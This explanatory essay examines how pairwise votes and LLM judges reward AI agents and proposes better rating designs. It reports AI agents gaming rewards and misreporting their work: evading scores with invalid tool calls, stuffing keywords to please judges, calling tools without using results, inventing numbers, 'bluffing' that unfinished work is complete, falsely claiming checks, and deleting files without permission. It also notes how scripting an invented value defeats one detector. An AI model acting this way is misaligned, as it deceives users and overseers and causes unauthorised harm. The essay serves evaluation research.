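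Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, a newer model and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed at about 50%. When they kept the newer model but left out the text that was missing in the original study, accuracy was barely better than guessing, but it did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore does not fully explain the original result.

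The critics found that the code had also shortened about a third of the programming problems, but they did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. They write in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that they would be somewhat surprised if the shortened problems explained most of the programming effect. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

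The original authors defend both choices in a reply on the same page. They argue that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check it.

The critics are right that the question-answering figures don't show what ordinary training does, because a developer who noticed that most questions were unanswerable would fix the data. But the reply is stronger for computer agents, because a judge who reads only the final report of a 150-step run lacks the evidence to check it, much as a reward model does without the passage. The programming result is stronger evidence, because the students could test every program and still accepted more wrong ones.

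Later work with chat models also found that ratings can rise while honesty falls. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of responses with the top rating to over 80%. In one of the study's tests, it also made four kinds of misleading language more common, including unverified claims and true statements that give a false impression.

### When skipping a check pays

A simple calculation shows how missed defects and a preference for speed can combine. Suppose one agent always checks its work, which removes every defect, and another saves time by skipping the check. Skipping leaves a defect in a share *d* of runs. Annotators miss a defect with probability *m*, and always reject the faster run when they notice one. If they notice nothing wrong, they choose the faster run with probability *s*. Then

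P(faster run wins) = s × [1 − d(1 − m)]

If the reward model can't recognise the defect either, it gives each habit a single score, and training favours skipping the check whenever this probability is above 50%. That happens when

m > 1 − (2s − 1) / (2sd)

| Runs with a defect if the agent skips the check | Skipping pays if annotators prefer speed 60% of the time and miss more than | Skipping pays if annotators prefer speed 75% of the time and miss more than |
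|---|---|---|
| 10% | pays at any miss rate | pays at any miss rate |
| 20% | 17% of defects | pays at any miss rate |
| 30% | 44% of defects | pays at any miss rate |
| 50% | 67% of defects | 33% of defects |

When defects are rare, an agent can win more comparisons by skipping the check, even if annotators catch every defect. If annotators prefer the faster of two defect-free runs 60% of the time, skipping the check wins more often than not whenever fewer than one run in six has a defect. A vote for a slightly faster run counts as much as a vote against a broken one, so many small wins can outweigh a few serious losses.

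The miss rates in the table are realistic. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers failed to fix 61% of hidden defects. At that miss rate, an agent that skips the check and leaves a defect in 30% of its runs would win about 53% of comparisons.

Training can also raise the miss rate. If it rose from 30% to 48%, as in the programming test by Wen and colleagues, the same agent's share of wins would rise from 47% to 51%. Skipping the check would then become an advantage, even though annotators had changed neither their standards nor their effort.

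A reward model that can recognise defects makes skipping less attractive. With the same 60% preference for speed and defects in 20% of runs, skipping is rewarded only if annotators miss more than about 27% of defects, up from 17%. When defects occur in 10% of runs, the threshold is about 4%.

The result also depends on annotators preferring speed, but DSArena users tended to choose the run that took longer. If annotators prefer longer runs, *s* is below 50% and skipping the check never benefits the agent in this model, but the agent could instead learn to spend time on work that adds nothing.

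### What has happened with working agents

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the software company Cursor trains its coding agent on users' reactions and can release a new version as often as every five hours. These reactions are not pairwise votes, but they create similar incentives.

The training produced modest gains. In a test against the previous version, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%.

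The agent also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. One was to make an invalid tool call on tasks it was likely to fail. The company initially discarded any example with an invalid call, so those failures stayed out of the training data. The company fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

The agent also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Some of those questions were probably useful, so an annotator reading one conversation would have had trouble spotting the problem. The team noticed it by monitoring how often the agent edited code, then changed the reward.

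Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users are trying to get work done. This is probably true of code that fails immediately. But one of the company's main measures counts an edit as a success if it stays in the user's code, and an edit with a defect that nobody notices would stay there too.

Agents can also exploit a judge's preference for certain words. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that automatically rewrote an agent's instructions to raise its score from an LLM judge. The judge weighted certain keywords heavily, so the system added an instruction to begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of them. This raised the score, even though the passage added no meaning.

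Rewarding visible effort has a similar weakness. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that some agents make the required tool calls without using the results. It attributes this partly to rewards that depend only on the final state and leave the steps in between unconstrained. But an annotator who rewarded agents just for making the calls would encourage the same behaviour.

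### When training on comparisons helps

*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports large improvements from training agents on comparisons made by an LLM judge. The agents planned trips and wrote research reports, tasks that have no single right answer a script could check.

For each travel request, the agent produces 16 runs. The judge, Qwen3-Max, compares the runs in pairs using their written reasoning, tool calls and final answers. It judges every pair in both orders and adds up the scores.

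Comparing all 16 runs with each other would take 120 comparisons. The researchers instead compare 15 of them with a reference run, use the results to arrange a knockout tournament, and rank the runs by how far they get. This takes 30 comparisons. The best run receives a reward of 1, the worst receives 0, and the others are evenly spaced between them. In a test with eight runs per task, the agent trained with the tournament had an average win rate of 32.5%, compared with 32.9% for one trained on every possible pair.

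Zhang and colleagues use comparisons because separate scores become less informative as an agent improves. Its runs start to receive similar scores, perhaps all between 0.8 and 0.9, and the random variation in the judge's scoring becomes about as large as the differences between runs.

The ArenaRL paper compares its method with training on example runs alone and with two methods, GRPO and GSPO, that score each run separately. The win rates are against reference runs by strong commercial models. For research reports, the win rates cover only the tasks on which the agent produced a valid answer.

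| Training method | Travel win rate | Research win rate | Valid research answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example runs only | 16.4% | 16.7% | 32% |
| GRPO | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% |
| GSPO | 17.2% | 25.2% | 21% |
| ArenaRL | 41.8% | 64.3% | 99% |

The rise in valid answers is the most convincing result, because it depends least on a judge's taste. The trained agent also found places more accurately in map searches, which have explicit measures of success.

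The win rates are harder to interpret because Qwen3-Max was the judge in training and one of the two judges in the final evaluation, so the agent may have learned some of Qwen3-Max's preferences. The researchers reply that the LLM verdicts agreed with human verdicts 73.9% of the time. Separate win rates from the second judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, would be a better test.

The experiment also changed two things at once, and either could explain the improvement. ArenaRL's judge compared runs with each other and considered how the agent had worked, while GRPO and GSPO used a separate score for each run, based only on its final answer.

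Reading the process helps a judge only if the record contains the necessary evidence. The paper's list of what the judge reads does not include the tools' results. A judge with only those inputs could see that an agent had looked up train times, but not whether its answer gave the times it found.

Even a full transcript may not be enough to expose cheating. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a language model the task, the agent's run and the recorded outcome, and asked whether the agent had exploited the scoring system. The model was right only 36.4% of the time. It missed 65% of the actual cases and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs. Among other things, it lacked records from the computer that hosted the test and information about how the reward was produced.

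Annotators don't have to be perfect for their preferences to be useful. Dandekar and colleagues analyse a simple case in which an annotator misjudges the value of one action in one situation by an amount δ. The mistake changes what the agent learns only if it is large enough to make the wrong action look best. Even then, the agent's expected total reward falls by at most

δ / (1 − γ)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.95 and the annotator is wrong by 0.2 points, the loss is at most 4 points. The proof assumes that annotators choose without random error and that the agent follows every preference exactly, so it can't predict losses for a real agent. But it suggests that a slight bias towards speed will do little harm where annotators can see a large difference in the quality of the work.

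The judge also has to stay accurate on new tasks and new kinds of behaviour. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, researchers adjusted a judge until it matched human labels on 80% of a small set of cases, but it matched only 51.9% on the full set. Agents also change as they train, so a judge may face tricks that were rare when developers tested it. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes one method that trains its reward model on the agent's current runs, but still lists the reliability of judges over long training as an unsolved problem.

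## Ways to make ratings follow correct work

A worse run can win votes because annotators don't notice its faults, or because a small advantage such as speed counts for as much as correct work. Asking annotators better questions can limit the influence of speed. To notice faults, they need better evidence, which usually costs more.

### Ask about success before speed

With a success gate, like the one in *RideWay*, speed counts only if both runs completed the task. If only one did, that run should win.

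The gate is only as reliable as its success check, but disagreement among a panel of judges can show where that check is weak. When the three LLM judges in *RideWay* were unanimous, a person agreed with their verdict 93.4% of the time, compared with 78.6% when they were split. Sending the split cases to a person would improve the check with little extra work.

Gates also reduce the number of votes on speed. If one agent completes 75% of tasks, another completes 50%, and their results are independent, both succeed in 37.5% of pairs. Researchers would need about 450 pairs to collect 170 votes on speed. Those votes would come mostly from easier tasks, and the agent that is faster on those might not be faster on hard ones.

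Even a perfect gate can leave agents with a reason to skip checks, because many narrow wins on speed can outweigh a few losses on correctness. To avoid this, the platform has to score completion and speed separately.

### Separate verdicts on completion, side effects and effort

In that example, separate scores would show that one agent completes 100% of its tasks, while the other completes 90% but is usually faster. A developer could then decide whether the extra speed is worth the defects.

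Separate verdicts on process and outcome also help when the agent isn't to blame for a failure. If an agent finds the right product but meets a login page before it can add the product to the cart, the judge built by Rosset and colleagues gives the run full marks for process and a fail for outcome. With a single vote, a rater would have to either penalize the agent for the login page or credit it for a task it didn't complete.

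The criteria need to be written carefully. Rosset and colleagues found that language models often added requirements the user had never stated. One early mistake could also lower an agent's scores on several later criteria. When a model wrote and scored the criteria together, it tailored them to what the agent had done, so the researchers now have the model write them before it sees the run. Better criteria accounted for roughly half of the improvement in the judge's kappa with human labels. People may also need to set their criteria before seeing a run, since some participants in the robot-arm study changed their priorities partway through.

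Separate verdicts can also reveal where a judge is weak. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, experts compared evaluation software on five dimensions. An LLM judge that could inspect the files matched the experts' overall winner in 39 of 40 cases, but it matched them only 50% of the time on the quality of the plan and 60% on whether the code followed the plan. The overall figure is less impressive because the experts preferred the same system in 79.5% of comparisons, so a judge that always chose that system would often have been right.

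The main drawback of asking separate questions is that they take more of the annotator's time. They may also add little if someone who likes a run answers all of them in its favour. Giving the questions to different people would help, because the person who checks completion doesn't need to know which run was faster.

Developers who want a single ranking still have to combine the verdicts. For chat answers, Arena combines human votes with automated fact-checks, which have a default weight of 25%. It added the checks because voters may miss factual errors, and found that preference and accuracy were only weakly related. Most of the models that people liked best lost points as the weight on accuracy rose. Because the ranking is a weighted sum, popularity can still make up for some errors.

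### List everything the agent changed

Software can compare the computer's state before and after a run and list the differences. For the agent that shared a whole folder instead of one report, the list would include "Client folder: private → public", so the annotator would no longer have to spot this change in a long recording.

*OpenComputer* (2026) shows how software can collect this information. Each application in its test environment has a small program that reads the application's files, settings, history and other data, because many conditions for success are visible in stored data but not in screenshots. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticizes LLM judges that read only the run, since important evidence often lies elsewhere in the environment.

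Someone has to build and test a checker for every application. *OpenComputer* automates much of this work and repairs faulty checks until they are reliable, because an unstable check could reward the wrong behaviour. On a user's own computer, the checking software would also need access to private accounts.

A list of changes won't show that an agent read a private file, or that it made a folder public for a minute and then private again. A message to an outside company may have effects that no program on the user's computer can detect. The list can also be too long to read, because opening an application may alter dozens of temporary files. Putting deletions, permission changes and messages to other people at the top would help, but a filter that hides routine changes might also hide a harmful one.

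*OpenComputer* uses its checkers to score agents, so it doesn't show whether annotators would vote better with a list. Researchers could test this by showing the same pairs to two groups of annotators, giving only one group the list, and including some runs with known side effects.

### Trace answers back to the work

An agent can also report a number it never calculated. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to catch this by tracing where each value in an answer came from.

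The check uses the benchmark's reference answer, which the agent never sees, to identify the important values in the agent's output. It then searches the record of the run and gives each value one of four labels:

- **Derived:** the value appears in the output of a command the agent ran.
- **Given:** the value was in the prompt or in a file the agent read.
- **Typed:** the agent wrote the value by hand.
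- **Ungrounded:** the value appears in none of these places.

A typed or ungrounded value isn't always suspicious, because some tasks allow a direct answer. A language model reviews unclear cases and needs two of three votes to classify a run as "gamed". This label means that the answer has no traceable calculation behind it, not that the agent intended to cheat.

Sediqin and colleagues applied the check to 97 professional tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam. The share of runs flagged as gamed ranged from 10.3% for Claude Opus 5 to 50.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Among runs that had passed the benchmark, the check flagged 1 of 22 by Claude Opus 5 and 10 of 21 by GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers reviewed by hand all 63 runs flagged for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and agreed that every one was gamed.

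To see what the check missed, they inserted correct answers into runs it had cleared. It flagged 36 of 38 when the value had no source, but only 2 of 45 when code the agent ran had written the value. An agent could therefore defeat the check by putting an invented number in a script and running it. Agents trained against this check might learn to do that.

The full trust layer has three other tests: whether the benchmark's grader gives the same result a second time, whether the agent's claim of success is true, and whether five repeated runs get similar scores. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes (22.6%) survived all four tests. On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, 76 of 180 passes (42.2%) survived, and unstable results were the most common reason for rejection.

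In the repeated runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 12 of them every time. An annotator who compares one run per agent can't tell whether a success was reliable or lucky, so luck can affect the comparison.

People often compare runs because no reference answer exists, so this method needs adapting before it can support their votes. An annotator could mark the main figures in each report, and software could then search the run for the source of each figure. This would show whether the agent calculated a figure, but not whether it used the right method.

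### Use experts where the method matters

Expert raters can notice faults that other people miss, such as the statistical errors in some DSArena reports. They can also agree closely with each other. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, three experts had a Fleiss' kappa (an extension of kappa to more than two raters) of 0.923, possibly because one system was usually much better.

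These experts needed 68 minutes per pair, so collecting 170 votes would take them about 193 hours. BrowserArena's annotators, whose task was much simpler, worked at a pace that would produce 170 votes in under three hours.

A cheaper approach is to have experts check a random sample of ordinary votes. If they reviewed 100 pairs and found that 20 votes had gone to the wrong run, the true error rate would probably be between 13% and 29%. A developer could use this estimate to judge whether the rest of the votes are good enough to train on.

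Expertise doesn't help when the evidence is missing. For example, a calendar expert who watches only the user's screen can't see six colleagues' invitations. Experts may also care about details that don't matter to the user, so their judgments are most useful on facts and methods, while the user's judgments are most useful on taste.

### Have an LLM judge find the evidence

LLM judges often disagreed with DSArena's users, and even AgentHorizon's best judge made many mistakes on the harder runs. An LLM judge that isn't reliable enough to decide the winner can still help an annotator find the few steps that matter.

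The judge built by Rosset and colleagues compares every screenshot with every criterion and keeps the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. It scores the run with and without the screenshots, which can expose a claim that the screenshots don't support. It wrongly passed about 1% to 8% of failed runs, compared with at least 22% and 45% for two older judges. Rosset and colleagues credit their judge's design, but the older judges also used older models, which could explain part of the gap.

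For the meeting task, such a judge could show the annotator the final guest list and the step where the agent dismissed the prompt to notify guests. The annotator would then decide what the evidence means. Hiding the judge's verdict would make it harder for the annotator to simply agree with it.

A judge can also collect new evidence by using what the agent made. In a November 2026 study, Arena had computer-use agents test applications by operating them. Training an application builder with a reward based only on these tests raised its rating by 50 Arena points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 57% on the usual scale.

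Annotators may check only the parts of a run that the judge flags. If the judge misses the public folder, they may take the lack of a warning as evidence that nothing went wrong. Developers can measure this by including runs with known faults that the judge missed. They should also avoid using a model to judge its own work, since Arena reports that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do.

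### Judge after seeing the consequences

Annotators usually have to predict how a result will turn out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested "hindsight feedback", in which the judge sees the consequences before rating the result.

In the main experiment, a chatbot advised shoppers who could not see all of a product's features. With ordinary feedback, an evaluator judges the conversation as soon as it ends. If the chatbot falsely says that a television has 8K resolution, the evaluator may expect a good purchase and reward the lie. With hindsight feedback, a simulated shopper first decides what to buy, and a language model simulates the result. The evaluator then chooses the better of two conversations, knowing whether each purchase met the shopper's needs. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about the product, so lying no longer makes the outcome look better.

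Llama-3.1-70B acted as the evaluator and simulated the outcomes. The researchers trained one chatbot on immediate feedback and another on hindsight feedback, then tested both with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Each person talked to one chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Participants gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

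| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before people learned the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility is −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the maximum is 1.

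People rated the hindsight-trained chatbot and the one trained on immediate feedback almost equally until they learned what they had bought. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random rating of the hindsight-trained chatbot would be higher than a random rating of the other about 49% of the time before people learned the outcome and 71% afterwards. These figures are rough because a five-point scale doesn't produce a true bell curve. The immediate ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback also did not correlate significantly with true utility.

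The people in this study tested the finished chatbots and did not supply the training feedback. The results show that immediate ratings can miss serious harm, but they don't show how well human votes cast with hindsight would train an agent. The shopping task also had a clear requirement and a quick result. Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of events will need more adaptable simulations.

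For some agent tasks, developers could simulate the consequences of the agent's actions in a test environment. If the agent was asked to schedule a Thursday meeting, for example, they could move the simulated calendar forward to Thursday and show the annotator which colleagues turned up. The simulation would have to use the invitations the agent actually sent, because one based on the agent's report would repeat any mistakes in the report. Other consequences, such as a client finding a contract the agent exposed, might take months or never happen, but the agent still took the risk.

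### Why Agent Arena does without pairwise votes

In Arena's Agent Mode, people use one agent for their own work, sometimes over hundreds of messages. To compare two agents, they would have to supervise the same job twice. Arena wanted a method that could scale with real use. In one week, its users gave agents 160,480 tasks.

Causal tracing works like a randomised trial. At the start of each session, Arena randomly chooses the main model that decides which tools to use. Arena doesn't tell the user which model it chose, even after they give feedback. It then extracts several signals from each session and estimates each model's effect:

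effect of model *m* = average result with *m* − average result across all models

For example, if users approve 70% of one model's tasks and the average across models is 62%, that model's effect is +8 percentage points. Random assignment prevents one model from systematically getting easier tasks or more forgiving users. Arena can use the same method to test tools and instructions, but its leaderboard at launch compared only the main models. The leaderboard gives more weight to recent sessions.

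The leaderboard started with five signals in June 2026. By November it had four, and their simple average gives the overall score.

| Signal | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | The user's final approval or disapproval | A failure the user hasn't noticed |
| Praise vs complaint | Whether the user writes more praise than complaints | A problem the user doesn't mention |
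| Steerability | How well the model follows the user's wishes and responds to corrections | A mistake the user never corrects |
| Bash reliability | How often the model causes a command-line error | A command that runs correctly but does the wrong thing |

The case for Arena's approach is strong. Its users know what they wanted and often keep working with the result, so they may find faults that a paid annotator would miss. They don't see two runs side by side, so a run's position on the screen or a small difference in time can't decide a vote. Arena also collects far more data than most studies that use pairwise votes.

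Random assignment doesn't correct a misleading signal. Suppose agent A completes 80% of its tasks and admits every failure. Agent B completes 70% and always claims success, and its users notice half of the false claims. If users approve everything that seems finished, A gets 80% approval and B gets 85%. Causal tracing would correctly estimate that B earns more approval, although B completes fewer tasks, and more sessions would only make that estimate more precise. A would lead only if users noticed more than two thirds of B's false claims.

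Arena has seen agents present incomplete work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". It describes bluffing as rarer than leaving part of a request unfinished, but more serious.

Some sessions may also end without feedback. If users leave a poor agent without clicking "disapprove", its completion score will be too high. Random assignment can't fix this, because the agent's behaviour affects who stays to give feedback. Arena may also switch to a different model during a session if a response is likely to fail, which makes it harder to attribute the result to one model.

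Arena has corrected two scores that could reward the wrong thing. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the steerability score originally measured only how a model responded to corrections, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and one that was right the first time got no credit. Arena changed this in September 2026. In October it fixed a similar problem in its score for command-line errors, which had left out sessions without errors and counted any successful command after a failure as a recovery.

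Arena also launched an Alignment Index in October, based on 90,000 sessions with 27 models. It tracks unauthorised actions, false claims about what the user said or did, and claims that unfinished work is complete. In some sessions, agents deleted files without permission or claimed to have done checks they never performed. The index addresses the problem more directly than user approval does, but it isn't part of the main agent score, so developers choosing an agent should look at both.

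Arena's signals avoid some problems of side-by-side voting, but they can still miss failures that users don't notice. Three of the four signals depend on the user's reactions, and the fourth measures command errors instead of the final result.

### Redesigning the message task

In Li and colleagues' message comparison, both agents told the recipient to disregard a mistaken message, but neither said what to do instead. The annotator chose the agent that finished six seconds sooner. A better rating form would define success before the annotator watches either run. In this case, success would mean that the recipient learns that the first message was wrong and what to do instead, before acting on it.

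The annotator would watch both recordings, with the times hidden, and see the final conversation and a list of other changes. The form would then ask these questions in order:

1. **For each run, did the recipient get everything they needed in time?** Yes, no or can't tell. Point to the message that shows this.
2. **For each run, did the agent make any unwanted changes?** None, minor or severe. List them.
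3. **For each run, was the agent's final report accurate?** Yes, no or no report.
4. **If neither run succeeded, which one leaves the user with less to put right?** A, B or no difference.
5. **If both runs succeeded, which one took less of the user's time and attention?** A, B or no difference. The form shows the times and the number of messages to the user only at this point.

The answers lead to a verdict as follows:

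| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Only one run caused severe damage | The other run is preferred, but passes only if it succeeded |
| Only one run succeeded, with no difference in severe damage | The successful run wins |
| Both succeeded, with no difference in severe damage | Question 5 decides which was more efficient |
| Neither succeeded, with no difference in severe damage | Both fail, and question 4 records which was closer |
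| The annotator can't tell whether a run succeeded | Another annotator gets more evidence |

For the original pair, the answer to question 1 is "no" for both runs, because neither recipient knew what to do instead. If there were no unwanted changes, both runs left the user with the same work to do, so the answer to question 4 is "no difference". The form has no question about speed. The rating therefore changes from a win for Agent A to two failures with no preference between them.

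This change could reverse a ranking. Suppose agents A and B attempt the same 100 tasks. Both fail on 50, and A is always slightly faster on those. On the other 50, only A succeeds on 20 and only B succeeds on 30. If the faster agent wins when both fail, A wins 70 to 30 and leads by about 147 rating points. Under the new form, B has a 30% completion rate and A has 20%. B also wins 30 of the 50 comparisons with a successful run, so it leads by about 70 points.

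Speed can still matter when it affects the outcome. If the agent first told a colleague to pay the wrong company, a correction that arrives after the payment is too late. Raters account for this in Question 1, where they judge whether the recipient got what they needed in time. A six-second difference would count only if the colleague paid during those six seconds.

Developers may still want to learn from pairs in which both agents failed, especially on hard tasks where success is rare. They can use the answers to question 4 to reward partial progress, but should keep those rewards below the reward for success.

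The new form takes longer than watching two short clips, and it still depends on a correct answer to question 1. An annotator who overlooks the missing instruction would mark both runs as successful, reach question 5 and probably choose the faster one again.
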